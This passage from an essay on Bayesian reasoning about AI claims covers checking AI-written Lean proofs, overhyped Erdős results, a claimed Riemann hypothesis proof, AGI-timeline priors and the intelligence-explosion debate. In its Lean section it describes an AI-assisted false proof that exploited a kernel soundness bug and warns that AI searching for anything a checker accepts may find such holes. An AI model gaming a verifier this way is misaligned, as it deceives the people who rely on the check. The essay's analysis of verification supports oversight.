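The last rival explanation, for a proof checked by computer, is that the code may not state the theorem people think it does. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem's statement and proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a third, and the same holds for every higher power. A careless programmer could write the theorem for Lean's natural numbers, which include zero.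 That version is false, because zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it can exist.

An error in the other direction, which makes a hard theorem easy, would be more dangerous, because there would then be a valid proof of the wrong statement. A simpler mismatch is already common. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that Lean had checked the main result in these papers, but a hurried reader could easily assume it had, because each paper came with some Lean code.

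### A worked example

Suppose a company is trying to prove a famous theorem. The prior probability is 0.1% that it has found a real proof and 5% that it has a flawed one. Otherwise it has nothing to announce. It would announce a real proof with 90% probability and a flawed one with 50% probability, because its staff would catch the flaw half the time.

In a million such situations, the company would announce 900 of its 1,000 real proofs and 25,000 of its 50,000 flawed ones. So 900 of the 25,900 announced proofs, or about 3.5%, would be real. The announcement makes a real proof about 35 times as probable, but flawed announcements still outnumber real ones by about 28 to 1.

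Now suppose outsiders run a check that 95% of real proofs pass but only 0.1% of flawed ones do. Of the 900 real proofs, 855 pass. Of the 25,000 flawed ones, 25 pass. A proof that passes is therefore real in 855 of 880 cases, or about 97%. If a proof fails, the probability that it is real drops to about 0.2%.

The starting point matters much less after the check than before it. Here is the same calculation for other priors, with everything else unchanged:

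| Prior for a real proof | After the announcement | After one check | After a second, independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 77% | 99.97% |
| 0.001% | 0.04% | 25% | 99.7% |

The optimist at the top of the table and the sceptic at the bottom start with priors a thousandfold apart, but two good checks bring them within half a percentage point of each other. Checking would also bring together the two readers whose views diverged over the unpublished proof. If the company published it and it passed one such check, the trusting reader would go from 50% to 99.9% and the suspicious one from 8% to about 99%.

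This depends on the check catching every common kind of flaw. Suppose one flawed proof in five is a logically valid proof of the wrong statement. A check of the logic alone will pass all of these, so at least 20% of flawed proofs will get through, and the probability that a passing proof is real falls from 97% to about 15%. Getting better at catching logical errors would barely raise that probability until somebody also reads the statement to confirm it is the right one.

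### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced results on the Erdős problems that turned out to have the "old answer" explanation. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Bloom's website lists many of them as open or solved. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", leaving out Sellke's phrase "listed as open". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the stronger version.

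Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on the website means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reported that OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had located existing papers.

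It should have seemed likely from the start that the answers already existed. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine notes that some of the solutions were already years old. A team led by Google DeepMind later ran its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Those figures weren't available in October 2025, but anyone at OpenAI could have asked Bloom what "open" meant on his site.

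Once a reader learns that GPT-5 found the solutions in existing papers, the announcement no longer supports the claim that the model can solve open problems. The probability of that claim should go back to roughly where it was before the announcement. It shouldn't fall far below that, because nobody had shown that the model tried to solve the problems and couldn't. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, therefore goes too far in taking the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The episode is, however, a reason to trust the next unchecked announcement from the same people less.

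Amateurs repeated the mistake within months. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and said he had now made this mistake twice.

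By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, and a separate AI tool confirmed the logic of the proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI released the result with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed whether the proof was right and how much it mattered, so readers didn't have to guess how carefully the company had checked it.

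### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes below a given size can't stray far from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. AI had already produced one false alarm by August 2026, when Howlett's *Scientific American* article *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that Claude had only made progress on a related question.

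On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, along with a more general version. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University each compiled the code.

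According to Lean's reference manual, when code compiles, the kernel has accepted a proof of the stated theorem from the definitions and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports. Three of the papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error. An error like that would have stopped Alpöge's code from compiling.

But compiling was not enough to show that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Logan (2025), in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had advertised a proof that compiled fully and had no gaps, and the hypothesis remained open for another year and a half. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had listed four questions for anyone who meets a large body of AI-written Lean code:

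- Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard was writing about AI-written proofs in general and OpenAI's October papers in particular. For many of those papers, nobody had yet run all the tests, though he had no reason to think they would fail. Sutherland and DeDeo had answered the question about compiling for Alpöge's code, but the other three questions remained.

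There was good reason to ask about bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, and the proof used this gap to establish something false. A second, independently written checker did check that part, but the version people ran was a week out of date and had a different bug, so it accepted the false proof too. Lean's developers fixed the kernel soon after another user isolated the fault.

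This affects the 0.1% in the worked example. An honest human mistake is very unlikely to fit a hole in the kernel, but an AI that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept may find one. As with the newspaper editor who owned a lottery ticket, what matters is how often false results take the one form that gets through. A checker's record with human proofs can therefore overstate its reliability with AI proofs.

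Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. By mid-October, users could recheck a proof with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent if ordinary set theory is. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

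On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that all four of Buzzard's questions had good answers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the reasons for each answer. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in print in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's code. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels, including the official one and the two described above, accepted the proof using the exported file, which malicious code in the original could not affect. The two communities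 said they had "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check and published the scripts so that others could repeat it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add the hard part of a proof as an assumption.

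The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected on the day of the announcement that no human could claim to understand the proof, and that no mathematician could confirm it "with full certainty". The complaint about understanding is fair, because two days later Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen steps it did not prove. But full certainty is too high a standard, since human referees don't provide it either. Also on the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours people using AI models had found problems in it.

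A Lean check cannot confirm how much of the proof was Claude's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he says he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, though he is a respected mathematician and his account is detailed. Readers can ignore his motives when judging whether the theorem is true, but not when judging what Claude could do without an expert.

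### When the prior stops mattering

Before the announcement, a low probability for the proof was reasonable. When asked, Claude had put the chance of success within forty days at 0.05%. With that prior and the other numbers from the worked example, an announcement and one good check raise the probability to about 94%. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, there was little point in arguing about whether the prior should have been 0.05% or 5%.

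The prior hardly matters when the check's likelihood ratio is much larger than the number of flawed announcements per real one. In the worked example, those figures were 950 and 28. A ratio that high requires that flawed results almost never pass, even when they come from a system that has been searching for ways to pass. The check must also be able to detect each serious alternative explanation. Lean's kernel would not have caught the Erdős mistake, because an old proof compiles as well as a new one, and a literature search would not have caught the Collatz bug.

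A check is much more useful if it takes little effort and outsiders can run it. Jaynes's doubters could run his programs on their own data, and Rubinstein could test Alpöge's code on his university's computers without Anthropic's permission. If only the company can run the check, readers again have to decide how much to trust the company's word. Many reports about AI fall between these cases. An outsider may be able to rerun a test on a public model but have no way to tell whether the answers were in its training data.

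Forecasts can't be checked this way. Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that AI will do all the work of AI researchers by 2030. Reviewers can examine the data and the arithmetic, but the forecast could still be wrong even if both are right, because the trend behind it may change in 2028. If 90% of correct forecasts and 60% of incorrect ones would pass the review, passing has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A reader who started at 1% would move to 1.5%, and one who started at 40% would move to 50%. Early signs, such as whether the trend holds through 2027, may bring their estimates closer together. Waiting until 2030 would settle the question, but that is too late for anyone who has to act on the forecast sooner.

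## How can anyone set a prior for something that has never happened?

Readers' priors matter far more for a forecast than they did for the Riemann proof, because readers can check so little of a forecast. The obvious way to set a prior is to look at how similar claims turned out, but it isn't clear which claims are similar, because nobody has ever built transformative AI or superintelligence.

In 2021 Karnofsky suggested that when people can't find a flaw in a forecast but still think it is "too wild", they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at things that makes the claim very unlikely. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, listeners think of all the other start-ups, almost none of which became anything like Google. If someone says college will be obsolete in ten years, listeners think of the hundreds of years in which it wasn't. Each way of looking at things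 picks out a reference class, a set of past cases to compare the new one with. The base rate, or how often the thing happened in that class, can then serve as a prior. The founder may still have good reasons to think her company is different, and those reasons count as evidence.

It is easy to set a prior for whether a start-up will succeed, because there are so many start-ups and a few have succeeded. For AI that matches humans at everything, the base rate so far is zero, and someone who took zero as a prior could never change their mind, whatever the evidence.

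### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace faced the same difficulty with the sunrise. Someone who has watched the sun rise on three mornings has never seen it fail to rise, but three mornings are a poor reason to be certain it will rise on the fourth.

His solution was to treat each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance, and to begin by regarding every possible value of that chance as equally likely. The same method works for a technology that people try and fail to build each year. Let p be the chance of success in any one year. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and its average over all values of p between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that next year will fail as well, given that n years already have. That is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of success next year is:

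1/(n + 2)

An easy way to remember this is to imagine one success and one failure before the first year. After n real failures, one of the n + 2 observations is a success.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Most people date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without success. The rule then gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021, and about a 20% chance of arriving from 2021 through 2036.

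Davidson thought this was much too high. By the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If they had counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%, though nothing about AI would have changed. The rule leaves out things everyone knows, such as that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will probably stand for about another month, which ignores how long most buildings last.

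### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy was to imagine more failures at the start. Let f be the chance of success in the first year. This is like having already seen 1/f trials, of which exactly one succeeded. After n more failures, the chance of success next year is:

1/(1/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2. To find the chance of success at some point in the next m years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure together and subtract the result from 1. Most terms cancel, leaving m/(1/f + n + m − 1).

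Davidson's best guess for f was 1/300, which implies an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years of trying. After 64 years without success, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI in the next sixteen years. The probability is 8.9% if f is 1/100 and 1.5% if f is 1/1,000.

Decades of failure count only slightly against AGI if f, the yearly chance assigned before any failures, is small. With f at 1/300, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. In this model, anyone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% needed an f of less than about 1 in 1,500, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than 1,500 years. "We've been trying for decades" is therefore a weak argument for a very low probability, and most of the disagreement is about f.

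The formula also determines how quickly failure should lower the estimate. If f is 1/100, a century of failure halves the yearly chance to 1 in 200. Davidson considered a version in which fifty years of failure would lower it to 1 in 600. He thought this drop was much too large, because fifty failures are not that surprising if each year had a 1% chance of success. In another version, a century of failure would lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 110, which he thought was far too little, because aless than even chance of about 37% makes a century of failure somewhat surprising. Such a small drop would make sense only for someone who was very sure from the start how hard AGI was.

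The starting date matters less if each year is weighted by its technological progress. Someone could say that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But very little research happened in most of those years. When Davidson weighted the years this way, the early start only lowered the result for an f of 1/300 from 4.2% to 3.1%.

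To choose f, Davidson used four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tried to allow for the failures that such a list leaves out. This class suggested values of f from 1/3,000 to 1/50. The second class was the rarer technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed there had been two in history, which put f below 1/130. The third class was the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If f were above 1/100 for all of these, we should expect an implausible number of transformative inventions in the next decade. The fourth class, famous mathematical conjectures, had the best data. Each conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year before AI began to solve them. But Davidson doubted that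 proving a conjecture was much like building AGI.

He considered all four arguments fairly weak, and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, agrees that the choice of reference classes makes a very big difference to the result. (The guide gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4%, but that is his result for 2036.)

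### Counting researchers and computation

A count of calendar years treats 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same as 2019, when more than 20,000 researchers published on it. So Davidson also tried counting research, treating each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one trial. He set the chance per trial so that this method would give the same answer as before for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930.

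Judging by its published papers, AI had been growing by about 11% a year. A field growing at that rate achieves each 1% increase about two and a half times as fast as a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 159 ordinary years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40. With an f of 1/300, the formula gives 40/498, or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future attempts, but when f is small the extra future attempts matter more.

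Davidson's other version counts 1% increases in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. He expected computation to become about a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and the most expensive training run to cost between $100 million and $100 billion, up from about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. These assumptions gave a probability of about 10%. He raised it to 15% after considering how much computation the human brain and evolution had used, mostly because he gave half the weight to versions that start the count much later, when AI developers could first afford about as much computation as a brain performs. Those versions don't treat the earlier decades of failure on weak machines as evidence against AGI.

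Davidson gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. He also gave 20% by 2100, and Karnofsky cites about 13% by 2060 from the same report. Moving from these figures to Karnofsky's own 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100 requires a likelihood ratio of only seven or eight, which is why Karnofsky denied that such forecasts face an enormous burden of proof.

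### The same calculation from the end of 2026

These figures are out of date. By December 2026, 70 years had passed without anyone building AGI in Davidson's sense, and ten years remained until the end of 2036. The table repeats the calendar-year calculation with these numbers. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio that would raise today's probability to 50%.

| Chance in the first year (f) | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% |
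|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 37 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 107 |

Nearly all of the drop in these chances is due to the shorter time remaining. For the sixteen years from 2027 to 2042, an f of 1/300 still gives 4.2%. Counting researchers instead of years gives about 5% by 2036, if the field has kept growing at 11% a year. Davidson calculated that his overall figure would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

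These numbers are priors, not sensible estimates of the chance of AGI today. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether it had succeeded. That person wouldn't know that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Everything AI has achieved is evidence to add to the prior, and the last column shows how strong that evidence would need to be.

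If f is 1/300, the evidence has to be 37 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as it is otherwise. Even if today's AI were certain to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036, its chance of existing in other worlds would have to be below 3%. That chance may be higher, because a world that gets AGI in 2045 could look much the same in 2026 as one that gets it by 2036. Suppose AI's progress proved that AGI would arrive by 2056 but gave no evidence of when. With an f of 1/300, the chance that it would arrive by 2036 would then be about 35%. To make AGI within ten years likely, we would therefore need evidence about the speed of the remaining progress, as well as evidence that AGI is fairly close.

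### Is this the most influential century?

Some doubts about superintelligence are based on a much broader reference class, all of history. The philosopher William MacAskill associates Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the view that the arrival of superintelligence would decide how the whole future of civilisation goes. If that view is right and superintelligence is coming soon, people alive today live at the most important moment there will ever be, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

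MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, turned this suspicion into an argument about priors. He measures people's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing it, and asks whether we are among the most influential people ever. Before looking at any evidence, he argues, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. In the same way, the prior chance that a given Scot is among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people, it is 1 in 100 million, and raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 10 million. By comparison, MacAskill says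 that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a ratio of about 3.

A tiny prior isn't necessarily a problem, as the lottery showed. But MacAskill thinks this claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely, because people notice the events of their own time more than those of other times, and may want their cause to matter. For example, Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to unify the country, calling this "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

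An earlier version, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), quantifies this. Suppose people in the most influential century would certainly see signs of it, but people in 1% of ordinary centuries would see equally convincing signs. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thought 1% was generous to the claim, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed. But this treats everyone's evidence as equally good. Li Si had nothing like today's measurements of AI progress, so putting his evidence in the same class as ours is also debatable.

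The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the prior itself and, according to MacAskill, proposed a Jeffreys prior, which is similar to Laplace's rule but starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. If we use it the same way as Laplace's rule, the chance that the decisive century comes next, after n centuries without it, is 1/(2n + 2). This is about 1 in 200 if we count the hundred or so centuries of civilisation, and about 1 in 6,000 if we count the 3,000 centuries since anatomically modern humans appeared. Both are far higher than MacAskill's priors, because an event that can happen only once is more likely to come early in a long series than late.

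MacAskill replied that the answer depends too much on the choice of reference class, as those two figures illustrate. He added that the method would have made it very likely that the most influential people lived in the past. He accepted that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but wanted to treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than as part of the prior. The final probability is the same either way, as long as each reason is counted exactly once.

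Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast number of people are still to come. Many people who call this a decisive time are unsure of that, because they think humanity may not survive it. Without the assumption, we have to work out the prior for each possible size of the future and then average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will follow. If this generation is the last, each person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential from now on. At 10% probability, that case adds 1 in 77,000 to the average, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the one in a million trillion we would get by assuming the vast future. Dividing by the average population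 would hide this, because that average is enormous.

Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but almost all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case where humanity soon dies out. The figure therefore supports the claim that this is a dangerous time much more than the combined claim that the future will be vast and that we will settle its course. If we accept MacAskill's principle, the prior for the combined claim is still as low as he said. MacAskill had already said, in a correction to his 2019 essay, that he meant the combined claim.

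Karnofsky, who thought there was a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, first gave an argument against his own view. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, so the prior for this one is less than 1 in 10 million. He then pointed out that we already know we live near the beginning of that span. If humanity ever founds a stable galaxy-wide civilisation, it might plausibly do so within the next 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. The century when this begins is a good candidate for the most important one, and each of the thousand has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being it. This change of reference class raised the prior as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would have.

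Karnofsky acknowledged that 1 in 1,000 was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. He gave further reasons to think this century is unusual, including its rapid economic growth and how recently people began working on AI. MacAskill accepts that growth and our early position make the present more influential than his prior suggests, but thinks these considerations apply to the next few thousand years about as well as they apply to today. In 2019 he put his final probability between 0.1% and 1%, and called the figures "very made-up". The bottom of that range roughly matches the prior Karnofsky arrived at. They define the claim a little differently, but most of their remaining disagreement is about the strength of the specific arguments about AI.

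This debate is only partly about AI capabilities. AGI could arrive in 2036 without making this the most influential century, just as electricity arrived without determining the next billion years. Karnofsky based his estimate on about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, at least a 50% chance that it would then replace humans as the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could build a lasting galactic civilisation. A low prior for all three happening is a reason to think that some step is less likely than he supposed, but it doesn't show which one.

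### When reference classes disagree

The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many reference classes, which can have very different base rates. AGI is a goal of a scientific field, a technology that would transform work, and something people have predicted before. Sceptics also use the record of AI hype as a reference class. These descriptions of AGI are all correct, so we can't use probability theory to choose among the classes.

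The problem is worse for some claims than for others. Davidson's values of f between 1/3,000 and 1/50 gave chances of AGI by 2036 between 0.5% and 12%, a factor of about 24. Karnofsky's two priors for the "most important century" claim differ by a factor of 10,000. One reason is that "most important century" is so abstract that almost any way of dividing up history seems to apply to it. A forecast of a particular technology by a particular date has fewer plausible comparisons, and data exist for some of them.

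We can choose between classes in reasonable ways. A class that ignores a fact everyone accepts is worse than a similar one that takes it into account. This is the best argument for Karnofsky's change of prior, because nobody doubts that we live before any galactic civilisation. Trying the same method on other cases also helps. Davidson asked whether his method would give too high a probability of discovering the philosopher's stone. He thought not, because no serious scientific field is looking for it, people searched for centuries without success, and there is much more reason to think it impossible.

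The same test can show that a sceptical class is too broad. Karnofsky noted that most people who call their cause hugely important must be wrong, but he was wary of dismissing them all. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and he distrusted any habit of thought that would reliably lead them to deny it. His argument is incomplete, because a rule of dismissing such claims would still have an excellent record if it were wrong in one century and right in ten thousand others. The rule becomes a bad one when people keep applying it after they have found evidence that the other centuries lacked.

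### Mixing several classes

Someone who can't choose between reference classes can give each a weight and take the average. When the classes are orders of magnitude apart, the highest prior mostly determines the average. If Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million get equal weight, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and it would hardly change if the lower figure were 1 in a trillion. To bring it below 1 in 10,000, a sceptic would need to be more than 90% sure that the 1 in 1,000 figure is the wrong one to use. So a sceptic who points out that a claim looks absurd under one reasonable reference class also has to explain why the classes that make it look less absurd deserve almost no weight.

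Davidson's model behaves the same way. Someone who gives a 20% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and otherwise uses an f of 1/300, gets a 3.2% probability of AGI by 2036 instead of 4.2%.

This also makes mixing easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can raise the average by adding one generous class. Past failures limit the abuse a little. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave equal weight to values of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 for f. If f was 1/10, there was only a 12% chance of getting through the next 64 years without AGI. If it was 1/1,000, the chance was 94%. By the end of 2020, Bayes' rule would have cut the weight on 1/10 from a third to about 7%. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. But past failures only reduce the weight of classes that made success likely by now. If someone adds a class that allows for AGI only from 2025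 onwards, earlier failures don't reduce its weight.

### Are these priors worth having?

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, denied that there is any clear "first trial" at building AGI, or any sensible probability of its success, and called the resulting prior "useless". The objection has considerable merit. Nobody ran an experiment in 1956 that had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI, and Davidson says repeatedly that his inputs are highly subjective. The decimal places in his results come from the formula, not from any measurement.

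The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a prior still rely on one. Suppose someone won't give a prior for AGI by 2036, agrees that the evidence from AI's progress has a likelihood ratio of 37, and still thinks the chance is below 10%. By Bayes' rule, their prior must have been below 0.3%. In Davidson's model, that requires an f of less than about 1 in 3,250, which is lower than he thought anyone could easily justify. Someone with that prior would have expected in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than 3,000 years. They may have good reasons for thinking so, or may decide on reflection that 37 was too high, but they need to recognize that they are making one of these choices before they can defend it.

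The reply doesn't show that a hidden prior is a precise number, or that Davidson's are accurate. It is more honest to give a range of priors and see whether the conclusion changes within it. With f between 1/1,000 and 1/100, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would leave the chance of AGI by 2036 at 11% or less, so people could agree that it was unlikely without settling on a prior. Evidence with a ratio of 37 would leave the chance between 26% and 69%, so people who agreed about all of that evidence could still disagree about whether AGI will probably arrive by then.

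## Is an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim?

Someone could expect AI to match human ability by 2036 and still find it far-fetched that AI would then quickly and greatly surpass it. Thorstad thinks the second claim deserves a very low probability until its advocates produce much better arguments. Some of his critics reply that accelerating growth has been normal for thousands of years. Both sides have good points, partly because they often use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things.

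### What Thorstad means by the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad takes his definition from the editors of a 2012 anthology, who said that every singularity hypothesis names a quantity, predicts that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and predicts that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems. The acceleration has to last until they are several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. For this high bar, he cites two advocates who set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

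With exponential growth, a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, or about 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most advocates of the intelligence explosion hypothesis therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold (about ten doublings) by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

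Thorstad warns that growth like this often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and economic models suggest that for much of the century it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is about 8 billion. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So advocates have to show both that AI's intelligence is growing at an accelerating rate now and that the acceleration will last through many more doublings.

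### His five reasons

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that it will:

- The hypothesis has a low prior, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
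- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad uses these reasons to put the burden of proof on advocates of an intelligence explosion, though he does not think they make one impossible. An explosion has to overcome every obstacle repeatedly, since any one of them could stop it. If there were four independent obstacles, each with a 70% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all four would be only 24%. So Thorstad thinks advocates owe "many excellent reasons" to expect such growth, not just a demonstration that it is physically possible or a few suggestive considerations.

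Thorstad argues that the two leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion don't adequately support it. Chalmers suggests that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would hold through a long series of improvements. Bostrom models the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty, and argues that the effort will be high and the difficulty low. Thorstad finds that Bostrom's reasons mostly describe plausible one-off gains, such as training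 a system on a much larger library, and don't show that the difficulty would stay low.

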